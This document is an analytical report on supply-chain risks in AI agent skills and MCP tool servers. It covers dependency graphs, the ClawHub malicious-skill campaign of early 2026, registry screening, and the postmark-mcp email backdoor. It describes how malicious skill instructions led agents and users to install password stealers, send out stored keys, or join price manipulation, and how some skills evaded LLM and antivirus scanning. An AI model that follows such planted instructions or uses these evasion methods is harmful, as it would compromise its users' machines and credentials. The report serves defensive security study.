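Unlike npm packages, skills have no standard way to list their dependencies so that other programs can read them. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, provides six fields, including name, description and licence, but none for dependencies. Authors can describe requirements in a free-text field or add their own fields. Only 1.40% of the skills had a field that could declare dependencies, such as `requires`.

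Most dependencies appear only in a skill's instructions or scripts. Existing tools can produce a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components, but they rely on machine-readable lists of packages. Jia and colleagues wrote SkillDepAnalyzer, which also reads the prose instructions. Its main difficulty is telling whether a skill needs a package or only mentions it.

Suppose a skill for editing PDFs contains the command `pip install pypdf`, explains that it draws charts with `reportlab`, and warns that `pdfkit` has caused errors. The install command is strong evidence, so the program records `pypdf` as a dependency immediately. For a name in ordinary text, it checks whether a package with exactly that name exists, then whether the surrounding words suggest the skill needs it. `reportlab` should pass both checks, but `pdfkit` should fail the second, so the program would keep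 it as a note outside the dependency graph.

The program identifies references to other skills by looking for a matching repository or file path as well as a name. It identifies services by signs such as a tool server's name or an API address. It then repeats the process for every skill it finds and looks up the dependencies of every package. It keeps a list of visited skills so that two skills that refer to each other don't cause an endless loop. It doesn't trace what a service depends on. The result is a bill of materials covering skills, packages and services.

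### How accurate the program is

Jia and colleagues tested the program on 500 skills, chosen to include enough examples of each kind of dependency. Two researchers agreed on labelling rules using 50 skills, then labelled all 500 independently. One recorded 1,583 dependencies and the other 1,590, with 1,581 in common. They discussed the 11 disputed cases and kept five, for a total of 1,586 dependencies.

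| Program | Dependencies tested | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDepAnalyzer | All | 92% | 98% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, a language model | All | 48% | 55% | 0.52 |
| SkillDepAnalyzer | Packages only | 89% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | Packages only | 60% | 56% | 0.58 |

The F1 score is twice the product of precision and sensitivity, divided by their sum. For the first row, that is 2 × 0.92 × 0.98 / (0.92 + 0.98) = 0.95. The program also scored 0.95 on a second set of 100 skills with dependency chains three to five levels deep. The language model used one fixed prompt, so its result is weak evidence of what language models can do on this task.

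Precision is probably lower across SkillsMP than in the test, because the 500 test skills averaged more than three dependencies each, while the program found none in 63% of all skills. This would not change the overall results much. If the program found every real dependency but also wrongly reported dependencies in 5% of the skills that had none, the true share of skills with dependencies would be 33% instead of the reported 36.6%. Such errors could distort results based on a few dozen skills much more.

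### What skills depend on

| Direct dependency | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| A package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| An outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

These figures include optional dependencies, so some of the 524,802 skills would work without the item they mention. Services are the most common kind of dependency. A study of only how skills reuse one another would miss about three quarters of the skills with dependencies.

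Names are a poor way to identify what a skill depends on, because 58.73% of skills share their name with another. Of the shared names, 88.76% appear in more than one repository, and 99.31% belong to files with different contents. If a skill tells the agent to use `code-review`, the result may depend on which skill of that name the user has installed. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a skill under a name that other skills already mention.

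Shared names also complicate the measurement. When SkillDepAnalyzer finds no exact match for a skill's name, it considers names with the same beginning or ending and ranks the candidates by details such as their repository, owner and GitHub stars. It discards weak matches, but a wrong match would add all of the wrong skill's dependencies to the graph.

Copying connects skills, but a dependency graph doesn't record these connections. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills from SkillsMP and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of the similar pairs, the two skills had different authors. A copied skill doesn't change when the original does, so it keeps flaws that the original's author later fixes, but a later takeover of the original doesn't affect it.

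The 66.8% figure is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues' detector had a precision of about 98% in a test, but the test included only 150 unrelated pairs, too few to show how often the detector errs across the roughly five billion pairs it scored. Estimates of exact duplicates also differ, although these should be easier to count. Zhu and colleagues found that 14.6% of skills were exact duplicates, while Jia and colleagues report 0.52%. Both compared file fingerprints, and the reason for the large difference is unclear.

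### How concentrated the dependencies are

Jia and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index. It is 0 if every item has the same number of dependents and approaches 1 as a few items take nearly all of them. For *n* items with *x*₁ to *x*ₙ dependents and an average of *m*, the index is:

**G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)**

Dividing G by 1 − 1/*n* makes ecosystems of different sizes comparable. Suppose four packages have 1, 1, 1 and 17 dependents. The average is 5, and the differences between packages add up to 96, counting each pair twice. G is therefore 96 / 160 = 0.6, and the adjusted index is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

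The adjusted index was 0.925 for skills that other skills depend on and 0.944 for packages, compared with 0.87 for npm. The npm figure comes from *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017), excludes optional dependencies, and describes npm on 1 January 2017, when its concentration was still rising. The comparison therefore shows that skill dependencies are more concentrated than npm's were in 2017, but not how they compare with npm's today.

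The Gini index can be close to 1 without a handful of items dominating, because thousands of items with one or two dependents each can push it up. The 20 most used skills received 14.12% of all links between skills, and the 20 most used packages received about 8.8% of links to packages. A more useful measure for a worst-case estimate would be the share of skills that a single compromised item could reach, as researchers measured for npm.

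### One skill, three others and 1,754 packages

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, defines amplification as the number of transitive dependencies for each direct one:

**amplification = transitive dependencies / max(direct dependencies, 1)**

Taking the larger of the direct count and 1 avoids dividing by zero when a project has no direct dependencies.

The skill `windows-95-web-designer` depends directly on three other skills and no packages. Those three lead to further skills, and the full graph contains 1,938 items, of which 1,754 are packages. Total amplification is therefore (1,938 − 3) / 3 = 645. Package amplification equals the number of packages, 1,754, because the skill has no direct packages. Jia and colleagues examined this and other extreme cases by hand and found that such skills often coordinate a workflow, using a more specialised skill for each step.

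Most skills are far less extreme. Median total amplification was 0.5, or one transitive dependency for every two direct ones, although the top 1% had at least 130.5. Arafat reports average amplification of 4.32 for npm, 1.50 for PyPI and 24.70 for Maven, based on 50 popular projects from each. These averages aren't comparable with the median for skills, because a few extreme projects can raise an average sharply. The npm projects averaged 52.8 transitive and 30.9 direct dependencies, and the ratio of those two averages is only 1.7, compared with the average amplification of 4.32.

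An agent given `windows-95-web-designer` could end up installing 1,754 packages, but only by loading the other skills and following their installation instructions, because the skill format has no mechanism that fetches dependencies. A request to design one page might need only a few of those skills. Similarly, most Java packages with a flaw somewhere in their dependencies never call the flawed code. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for each run of an agent, recording which skills were available and which the agent activated. Such records would show how much of the dependency graph agents use.

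Some skills also refer to each other in circles, and 30.41% of skills with dependencies lead to at least one such loop. In one suite about storing Bitcoin, 140 skills refer to one another, so a malicious change to any of them could affect someone who installed a different one. However, all 140 come from the same repository, so a user has to trust only one publisher.

### What a reader of the top-level skill misses

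Jia and colleagues found that skills inherited 71.87% of their npm packages and 73.33% of their PyPI packages from other skills. These percentages appear to count each pair of a skill and a package, so `windows-95-web-designer` alone would contribute 1,754 pairs. They therefore describe the links in the graph better than they describe a typical skill. For example, 1,495 skills depend directly on the npm package `rimraf`, which deletes files and folders, and another 5,160 inherit it without naming it.

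The same study searched the graph for possible security problems. The last column shows how many of the affected skills had the problem only in their dependencies, where someone reading the skill itself wouldn't see it.

| What the search found | Skills affected | Only through dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Skills publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13.4%) |
| Text patterns for downloading and running code | 6,097 | 3,888 (63.8%) |
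| The npm package `axios`, in any version | 3,413 | 3,345 (98.0%) |
| Tool servers publicly reported as vulnerable or malicious | 29 | 27 (93.1%) |
| Access to code repositories or issue trackers | 3,566 | 2,600 (72.9%) |

The 13.4% figure for malicious skills is 26 of the 194 affected skills. Jia and colleagues describe it as 13.40% of skills, which would be about 192,000, but all 194 are only 0.014% of the skills studied. Some of the cases are real, including copies of the known malicious skill `clawhub1` that were still available in another repository, and the researchers reported them to the developers. However, 168 of the 194 showed the problem in the skill itself, so checking dependencies adds much less for known malicious skills than it does for packages.

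The pattern matches are only warnings for a reviewer to check, since many legitimate programs also download and run a script during installation. Access to a code repository raises severity (*s*) but isn't itself a flaw.

Attackers published malicious versions of `axios`, a popular package for sending web requests, that were available for only a few hours. The 3,413 skills lead to the package, but the search doesn't show that any of them installed a malicious version. Jia and colleagues found that the problem came from install commands that don't specify a version, which fetch whatever version is available at the time. A user who ran such a command during the attack could have received malware, but running it today would normally install a clean release. Estimating exposure would require the number of installations during those hours.

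The 29 skills linked to reported tool servers also need separating by type of problem. The list includes `postmark-mcp`, which secretly copied users' emails, and ordinary servers with accidental flaws, whose danger depends on the installed version. The 27 inherited cases may come from only a few publishers, since skills in one repository often depend on each other. For example, several skills in one repository inherit `postmark-mcp` from the same neighbour, `aegis-research-lab`.

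*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a later study, checked package versions and found that 1,555 skills, or 3.2% of its collection, depended on a version with a known vulnerability. These made up 49.6% of the skills whose dependencies could be matched to exact versions, which implies that only about 3,100 skills, or 6.5% of the collection, could be matched. The 3.2% is therefore weak evidence about the rest. In 78.3% of cases, the vulnerability was already public when the skill was published, and the median gap was 676 days. Skill authors had specified only 22.8% of the vulnerable versions themselves. The others came from lists of transitive dependencies or from package names without a version, for which the study's software selected one.

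### Manifests, lockfiles and audit commands

Jia and colleagues propose that registries require a typed manifest, a file that separately lists the skills, packages and services a skill depends on, with the source and version of each. They also want installers to treat skills that depend on each other as a unit and to stop if a required skill is missing or incompatible. Skill authors would keep a lockfile, which records the exact version and source of everything a skill uses. With this information, an audit command like npm's could search the whole dependency graph for known vulnerabilities.

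Manifests help only if authors fill them in, and authors often skip the existing optional fields. Only 11.25% of skills state a licence, and only 20.12% state a version. Requiring a manifest would solve this for new skills, but a tool like SkillDepAnalyzer would still be needed for the million or more existing skills and to catch dependencies that authors leave out.

Developers have already built parts of this system. GitHub (2026) introduced a command that installs skills, records their source in the skill file and can pin them to one version. Microsoft's *APM*, a package manager for AI agents, has a manifest, a lockfile and an audit command that checks for hidden text and unexpected file changes. It also requires consent before adding a tool server that arrives through another package. But Microsoft's *OpenAPM v0.1*, the draft standard behind it, defines a transitive dependency as one that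 a package declares in its manifest, so a tool server that a skill mentions only in its instructions would not count.

Lockfiles prevent an unexpected malicious release from replacing a safe version, but they can also keep a vulnerable version in place. GitHub's command, for example, skips skills pinned to a specific version when it updates the others. In npm, exact version requirements were one of the main reasons vulnerabilities persisted, and many of the vulnerable versions in the later study of skills came from lockfiles. Lockfiles therefore need regular audits and updates to reduce *d*, the time a flaw lasts.

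None of these remedies has yet been tested for its effect on risk. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposed a lockfile and a bill of materials for skills and tested the speed of its software, which worked out the dependencies of 500 skills in under half a second. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposed blocking any skill whose dependencies are unknown, but left the rule's practical usefulness for later evaluation. A useful trial would compare how long vulnerable dependencies remain in projects with and without these tools, as Hasan and colleagues did for automated updates in Maven. Ideally, projects would be assigned to the two groups at random.

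## Malicious skills on ClawHub before and after screening

Lockfiles and manifests for skills remain untested, but ClawHub, the skill registry for the OpenClaw agent, introduced scanning during a real attack. It began scanning skills in February 2026, days after researchers had found hundreds of malicious ones. About 12% of its skills were malicious at the start of February, and ClawHub classed 0.3% as malicious at the end of May. Factors other than scanning explain most of that drop.

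### The campaign of January and February 2026

The first malicious skills appeared in January. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reported 14 of them, including one that reached ClawHub's front page. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February.

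The security company Koi then audited the whole catalogue. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills out of 2,857. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) dates the disclosure to 1 February.

A few accounts had published most of these skills. On 2 February, *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that all 314 skills VirusTotal had analysed from a publisher called hightower6eu were malicious. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* later put that publisher's total at 354. Another account, sakaen736jih, was uploading a new malicious skill every few minutes, probably with an automated script. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

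On 16 February, Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824. The catalogue had more than 10,700 skills by then. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a higher count from the security team Antiy CERT, which attributed 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 to one account. No account in the other reports had more than 354, so Antiy may have counted several versions or copies of the same skill.

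### How the skills led users to malware

Most of the skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or programs that summarise YouTube videos. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line program. The documentation looked professional but included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first.

On Windows, the helper was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't open to inspect. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into the terminal. The command, which was encoded to hide its purpose, downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

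Koi also found six skills outside the main campaign. Two worked as advertised but hid a command in the middle of their code that gave the attacker control of the computer when the agent searched a betting market. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored access keys to an outside address.

The main campaign was hard for ordinary antivirus software to detect because its skills contained almost no code. VirusTotal found that no antivirus engine flagged one typical skill, although 16 engines flagged the Mac program it led to. To detect the skill, a scanner had to identify instructions telling the user to run an untrusted program.

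### What the screening did

OpenClaw announced the screening on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. OpenClaw's announcement describes the process. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub bundles the files, computes their fingerprint and looks for an existing VirusTotal result. If there is none, it uploads the bundle, and a language model reads the instructions and any scripts. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

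The scan runs after publication, so users may be able to download a skill before the result arrives. Suspicious skills also stay available, whereas PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project until its staff have reviewed it. By the end of May, ClawHub had classed more than a third of its skills as suspicious, so the warning gives users little help in choosing. OpenClaw warned that the scans wouldn't catch everything, especially attacks written in plain language.

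Attackers adapted by moving more of the attack outside the registry. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes skills that no longer contained an encoded command. Their documentation sent users to a convincing website, which supplied the malware. Some of the January skills had already kept the Mac command on an outside page.

### What researchers found afterwards

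Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked.

| Skill | What it did | Likely reason it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for TradingView, a service for market traders | Led Mac users to password-stealing malware | The harmful command was on an outside page |
| `omnicogg` | Delivered Atomic Stealer | 22 MB of padding made a file too large for many scanners |
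| `money-radar` | Gave financial advice that earned its publisher commissions | It contained no malware and fetched its links from an outside site |
| `letssendit` | Had agents pool cryptocurrency for a price-manipulation scheme | The fraud was in the instructions, with no conventional malware |

The two TradingView skills are the clearest screening failure. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May with almost the same lure as the February campaign, and ClawHub's automated review passed one and gave no verdict on the other. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a minimum, because Unit 42 doesn't present its study as a complete search of the catalogue.

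On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, may detect schemes that antivirus software misses, but there is little data on how well it detects malware. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May, SkillSpector had flagged 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious and had no result for the other 192.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, examined 66,157 ClawHub skills from a snapshot dated 20 April. Their program translates a skill's written instructions into simple code, joins this to the skill's scripts and traces where sensitive data could go. It flagged 2,473 candidates, which the researchers ran in isolation with fake credentials. After reviewing the evidence by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the skills examined.

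The 627 malicious skills in the snapshot probably included archived copies or blocked listings, so the count probably overstates how many survived ten weeks of screening. The publisher hightower6eu accounted for 354 of them, the same number Bitdefender had counted in February, and sakaen736jih accounted for 198. According to Unit 42, ClawHub had removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. Without those two publishers, 75 of 65,605 skills were malicious, or 0.11%.

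When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, they could identify only 23 of the 627 skills in the registry. ClawHub labelled 19 of these malicious and four suspicious. Under the policy announced in February, users could still download the four suspicious skills.

### Why 11.9% and 0.3% are not comparable

The malicious share of skills was 11.9% (341 of 2,857) in Koi's audit and 0.3% (206 of 67,453) in the 31 May snapshot, about 39 times lower. Screening could have contributed to this drop, but the growth of the catalogue had a much larger effect. If ClawHub had removed nothing and attackers had added nothing, the original 341 skills would have made up 0.5% of the May catalogue.

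The two figures also measure different things. Koi counted malicious skills that anyone could install. The 206 are skills that ClawHub had already identified as malicious, and its policy is to block their download. The 0.3% therefore leaves out malicious skills that the screening had missed, which were the most dangerous to users in May. It also leaves out malicious skills that ClawHub had deleted.

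Koi and ClawHub also differ in what they count as malicious and how they check it. Koi's researcher checked each of the 341 findings, while a language model produced almost all of ClawHub's verdicts. Some of the skills ClawHub judged malicious were tools that help people abuse other services. One automated a web browser and advertised ways around CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots. That skill might not harm the person who installed it, and Koi's audit might not have counted it.

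Even if the number of malicious skills did fall, removing a few accounts could have been the main cause. Two publishers produced 88% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, so deleting everything from those two publishers would have had a large effect even without a scanner. The attackers might also have left ClawHub once the campaign became public.

The share of new skills that are malicious would be a better measure, because old skills don't dilute it. Between the original audit and 16 February, the catalogue grew by about 7,843 skills and Koi's count of malicious skills grew by 483, which gives a rough estimate of 6.2%. This is lower than the original audit's 11.9%, but the period includes days before and after screening began, and some of the 483 may be older skills that Koi missed the first time.

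Screening probably made it harder to publish hundreds of near-identical skills, since a scanner that recognises one should recognise many of the others. Researchers haven't since reported another ClawHub campaign of that size. But the TradingView skills show that an attacker could reuse the best-known lure three months later. No published data separates the effect of screening from the effect of removing accounts.

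### What a fair test would need

A fair before-and-after test would start with a copy of every skill uploaded in the months around 7 February, including those that ClawHub later deleted. The records would need to show when each skill was uploaded, scanned, and blocked or removed, if it was. Reviewers would label random samples from both periods using the same definition of malicious, without knowing the upload dates or scan results. If 6% of uploads were malicious before screening and 0.3% afterwards, a sample of 1,000 from each period would contain about 60 malicious skills before and three after. That difference would be too large to attribute to chance if the uploads were independent.

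A comparison of ClawHub before and after screening should count malicious publishers and distinct attacks as well as uploads, because one person can publish hundreds of copies, so uploads in a campaign aren't independent. It would also need a comparison registry that didn't introduce screening at the same time, to show whether malicious uploads were falling anyway. The most useful outcome to measure would be how many people downloaded malicious skills before ClawHub blocked them, because a scanner can reduce harm by acting faster even if attackers upload just as much.

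Outside researchers would struggle to run this test now. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June. Their surviving copy ends on 20 March, six weeks after screening began. They also show that a missing listing can't be counted as a successful removal. Of the 65,175 skills listed on 22 June, 1,601 had disappeared by 14 July, but authors may have withdrawn many of these themselves. OpenClaw could help by giving researchers controlled access to its upload and moderation records.

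### Why estimates range from 0.16% to nearly 20%

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest widely cited estimate of the share of skills that are malicious, 0.16%. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills on GitHub, so the estimate doesn't describe ClawHub. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates, then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and recorded its behaviour. Of these, 762 showed warning signs, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious.

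Requiring malicious behaviour to appear in a test makes false alarms rare but misses attacks that start after the test ends, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, they classed 1.9% as missed attacks and 93.2% as having triggers that the test hadn't activated. Applying the 1.9% to all unconfirmed candidates adds about 78 malicious skills and raises the estimate to 0.24%. If every skill with an unactivated trigger were also malicious, the estimate would be about 4%. The true figure depends on how many of those triggers were harmful, which the study doesn't establish.

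Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports malicious behaviour in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills analysed in the first week of February, a much higher estimate. The campaign was then at its peak, ClawHub was still small, and attackers were publishing many copies of the same skill. Bitdefender also published the highest estimate, almost 900 malicious skills, or nearly 20% of the total. Its researchers analysed about 400 of these in depth, which would be roughly 8% of the 5,000 or so skills then available.

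In its *Technical Report* (2026), the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills through manual review. It didn't have time to check everything its scanner had flagged, so the count may be low. Zhao and colleagues report that Snyk's collection held 3,984 skills, so the confirmed malicious skills make up 1.9% of it.

| Study | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
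| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes, January | 157, after running them and manual review | 0.16% |
| Koi | ClawHub, around 1 February | 341, after manual checks | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, first week of February | Skills showing malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| Bitdefender, *Technical Advisory* | ClawHub, initial scans | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% |
| *Technical Report* | ClawHub and popular skills from skills.sh | 76, with manual review incomplete | 1.9% |
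| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 20 April | 627, after manual review | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, 31 May | 206, by automated verdict | 0.3% |

Copies affect all of these percentages. Of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 85 came from one publisher, and each of those imitated a different brand. Without that publisher, their estimate would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%. Counting every copy makes sense when estimating how likely someone is to come across a malicious skill, but counting publishers is better for estimating how many attackers a registry faces.

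### Downloads and time to removal

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu's skills in early February, or about 20 per skill, and lists some of them among the most downloaded on ClawHub. The download count is the closest available figure to *n*, the number of installations, but it could be far from the number of victims. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated their download counts. One person may also have downloaded several skills, and downloading a skill from the main campaign infected a computer only if the user or agent then installed the supposed prerequisite.

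Many ClawHub downloads appear to come from automated programs, perhaps crawlers and security scanners, rather than from people who use the skills. Xiong and Zhang found a median of 515 downloads per skill in June, although 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment.

Data on *d*, the time a problem lasts, is just as limited. The February reports don't include removal dates for individual skills. The security company JFrog publicly identified `omnicogg` in March, and it was still available in mid-May, at least six weeks later. For the two TradingView skills, Unit 42 gives the upload date but not the removal date.

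Removing a skill also doesn't end the harm to computers it has already infected. Unit 42 found that some fake updater skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers' server after the user deleted the skill. The main server from the February campaign was still active more than three months after its disclosure. Estimating how many computers it reached would require data from antivirus companies or network operators, because ClawHub can record downloads but not what users run afterwards.

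## The postmark-mcp backdoor and how many people run a given server

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people ClawHub's malicious skills harmed, and the same is true of `postmark-mcp`, a tool server that secretly copied its users' emails to its author in September 2025. Koi, the security company that later audited ClawHub, discovered the backdoor and estimated that it affected about 300 organisations. Koi started from a weekly download count and guessed the other figures in the estimate.

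### Ten days on npm

Companies use Postmark to send email. Its official tool server, which lets an AI assistant send messages through a Postmark account, was on GitHub. According to Koi, a software engineer in Paris copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. Paubox reports that Postmark said it had no connection with the npm package. A detector that compares new npm names with popular npm names would probably have missed this copy, because the original wasn't on npm.

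Koi counted 15 clean versions of postmark-mcp before version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address apparently belonging to the developer. The assistant still received the usual confirmation that the message had been sent.

Those 15 versions took only two days. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the first release to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi describes the tool as having earned its users' trust over those versions, but that was little time to build trust, and a version number like 1.0.16 can make a new package look mature.

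Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The developer had by then deleted the package, after Koi asked for an explanation, so the malicious version was on npm for about eight days at most. Copies already installed still had the backdoor.

### Recomputing Koi's estimate

Koi's calculation has two steps:

**1,500 downloads a week × 20% in use = 300 organisations**

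**300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day**

The first step assumes that each download was a separate installation, that 20% of the installations were in use, each at a different organisation, and that all of those had the malicious version. The second step assumes that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the tool. The backdoor copied only mail sent through the tool, and a developer trying it out might send only a few messages. Koi calls the calculation a guess and gives no data for the 20% or the number of emails.

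Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week also can't have been a steady rate. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of 1,643 downloads before removal, but ten days at 1,500 a week would have produced about 2,140. Koi's figure therefore covers most of the time the package was available, probably including the two days when it was clean.

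The 1,643 downloads were spread over at least 16 versions, or about 100 per version. Security scanners and mirrors (services that keep copies of a registry) fetch new versions automatically. If they fetched each version 50 times, they would account for 800 of the downloads, or about half. The table keeps Koi's other assumptions and changes only the share of downloads that became working installations.

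| Share of 1,500 downloads in use | Organisations affected | Emails copied per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 750–3,750 |
| 20% (Koi) | 300 | 3,000–15,000 |
| 50% | 750 | 7,500–37,500 |

The exposure formula also includes the number of days. If 300 organisations installed the malicious version at a steady pace over eight days, an average of 150 were running it during that period. That makes 1,200 installation-days and 12,000 to 60,000 copied emails by 25 September, plus any emails the remaining copies sent later.

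Postmark may be able to replace these guesses with a count. The tool sent its messages through Postmark, so the company's delivery records could show how many accounts sent copies to the developer's address.

### What a download count measures

A download count records how many times a person or program fetched a package from a registry. It doesn't measure how many computers still have the package or how many people use it. Automated builds, which reassemble and test a company's software after every change, can fetch the same package many times a day.

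pepy.tech's *instinct-mcp* page shows how hard these counts are to interpret. This small tool server had 1,718 downloads from PyPI in 30 days, including automated builds, but only one in the last 24 hours. Its three most downloaded versions had 455, 425 and 410 downloads over a quarter. Such similar numbers are what one would expect if programs fetched every release regardless of demand, though each version may also have had its own turn as the newest.

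Updates also inflate download totals. WP Mayor's *Plugin Pulse*, which tracks add-ons for the website software WordPress, notes that the WordPress download counter includes every update that every site has ever fetched. An add-on with weekly releases can therefore collect far more downloads than one with the same number of users but yearly releases.

Tool servers are another source of repeat downloads, because an agent may start a server many times a day and some launch commands check the registry each time. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) reports that an assistant on one workstation at the security company Corelight started a single server 162 times in a week. Most launches reused files already on the computer, but the software still rebuilt the server's environment about every two days.

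These habits greatly affect the best-known estimate of total use. PulseMCP, a directory of tool servers, estimates that local servers were downloaded 67 million times in April 2026, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. That would mean 67 million installations if each fetched its server once that month, about 4.5 million if each fetched it every two days, and fewer than 100,000 if each launched it 162 times a week and fetched it every time.

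Nordic APIs divides the 67 million monthly downloads by roughly 50 million developers worldwide and concludes that each developer downloads more than one server a month. That average treats every download as a developer's decision, but coding agents make some of those decisions. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents install deprecated servers they know from their training data.

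Download counts can also understate how many people use a server. A company may download a server once and copy it to hundreds of computers, and connecting to a remote server doesn't require a download. Glama (2025) found in its own survey that users overwhelmingly preferred remote servers, though Glama hosts tool servers and so benefits from that preference.

A registry can get closer to *n*, the number of installations, by counting running copies. Drupal, another system for building websites, counts the sites that report using each add-on. In the week of 15 November 2026, 29 sites reported using its package of example tool servers. This count misses sites that have turned reporting off, but it counts each site only once, even if the site downloads the package ten times.

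### Pinned servers that still changed

Pinning, which means naming an exact version to run, would have protected anyone who chose a clean version of `postmark-mcp`. But although the server at Corelight was pinned, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handled encryption.

The server's developers had supplied a lockfile, but the launch program, `uvx`, ignored it and used the package's looser list of requirements. Each rebuild therefore fetched whatever dependency versions PyPI offered at the time, while the server's own version number stayed the same.

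Corelight then reviewed a non-random sample of 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or when someone installed the server or built an image of it. Fetching dependencies once at installation is much less risky than fetching them at every launch.

How often a server rebuilds affects its chance of picking up a malicious dependency. Suppose an attacker's release stays online for three hours. A server that rebuilds once every 48 hours, at a random time, has about a 6% chance of fetching it (3 ÷ 48). A server that fetches its dependencies at every launch will almost certainly get it if the user is working during those hours.

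Corelight also tested a remedy by installing five servers once from complete lockfiles, turning off update checks and starting the installed copies directly. The servers' packages never changed over two weeks and 457 launches. The drawback was older code. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already behind the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day, including some that affected security.

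### A few popular servers and many unused ones

Even an accurate total wouldn't show how many people run a particular server. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) used GitHub stars to estimate how use is distributed among 2,874 servers listed by PulseMCP. The top ten servers had 45.7% of all stars, and the top 10% (about 287 servers) had 88.3%.

Stars measure attention, and the Social Science Research Council's *Read, Write, Act* (2025), an article on the same data, warns that they don't measure downloads. They also apply to a whole project, not just its tool server. Browser Use, which lets agents control a web browser, had 61,000 stars, but many people use it without its tool server. The same is true of MindsDB, a database product older than MCP that is also in the top ten. Use of tool servers could therefore be more or less concentrated than stars are.

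Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building servers, similarly told The Pragmatic Engineer that perhaps ten servers are heavily used, while a huge number of public ones have almost no users. Lowin also said that many companies build internal servers, which public directories don't list. The usage estimate is one informed person's impression, but it fits Afsar's finding that only about half of a random sample of local servers would start.

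If use is this concentrated, auditing the few dozen most used servers would cover a large share of installations, but it would probably have missed `postmark-mcp`, which was ten days old when Koi reported it.

### Two servers per employee

Data from inside companies could avoid the problems with downloads and stars. The most quoted figure, from the security company Clutch Security, is that 15.28% of employees run tool servers, about two each. NHI Mgmt Group identifies Clutch's report as *MCP Servers: What We Found When We Actually Looked*, published on 4 December 2025.

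The summary by nhi-mgmt-group, *MCP Servers Under the Microscope*, applies these rates to an organisation with 10,000 employees:

**10,000 × 15.28% × 2 = 3,056 servers**

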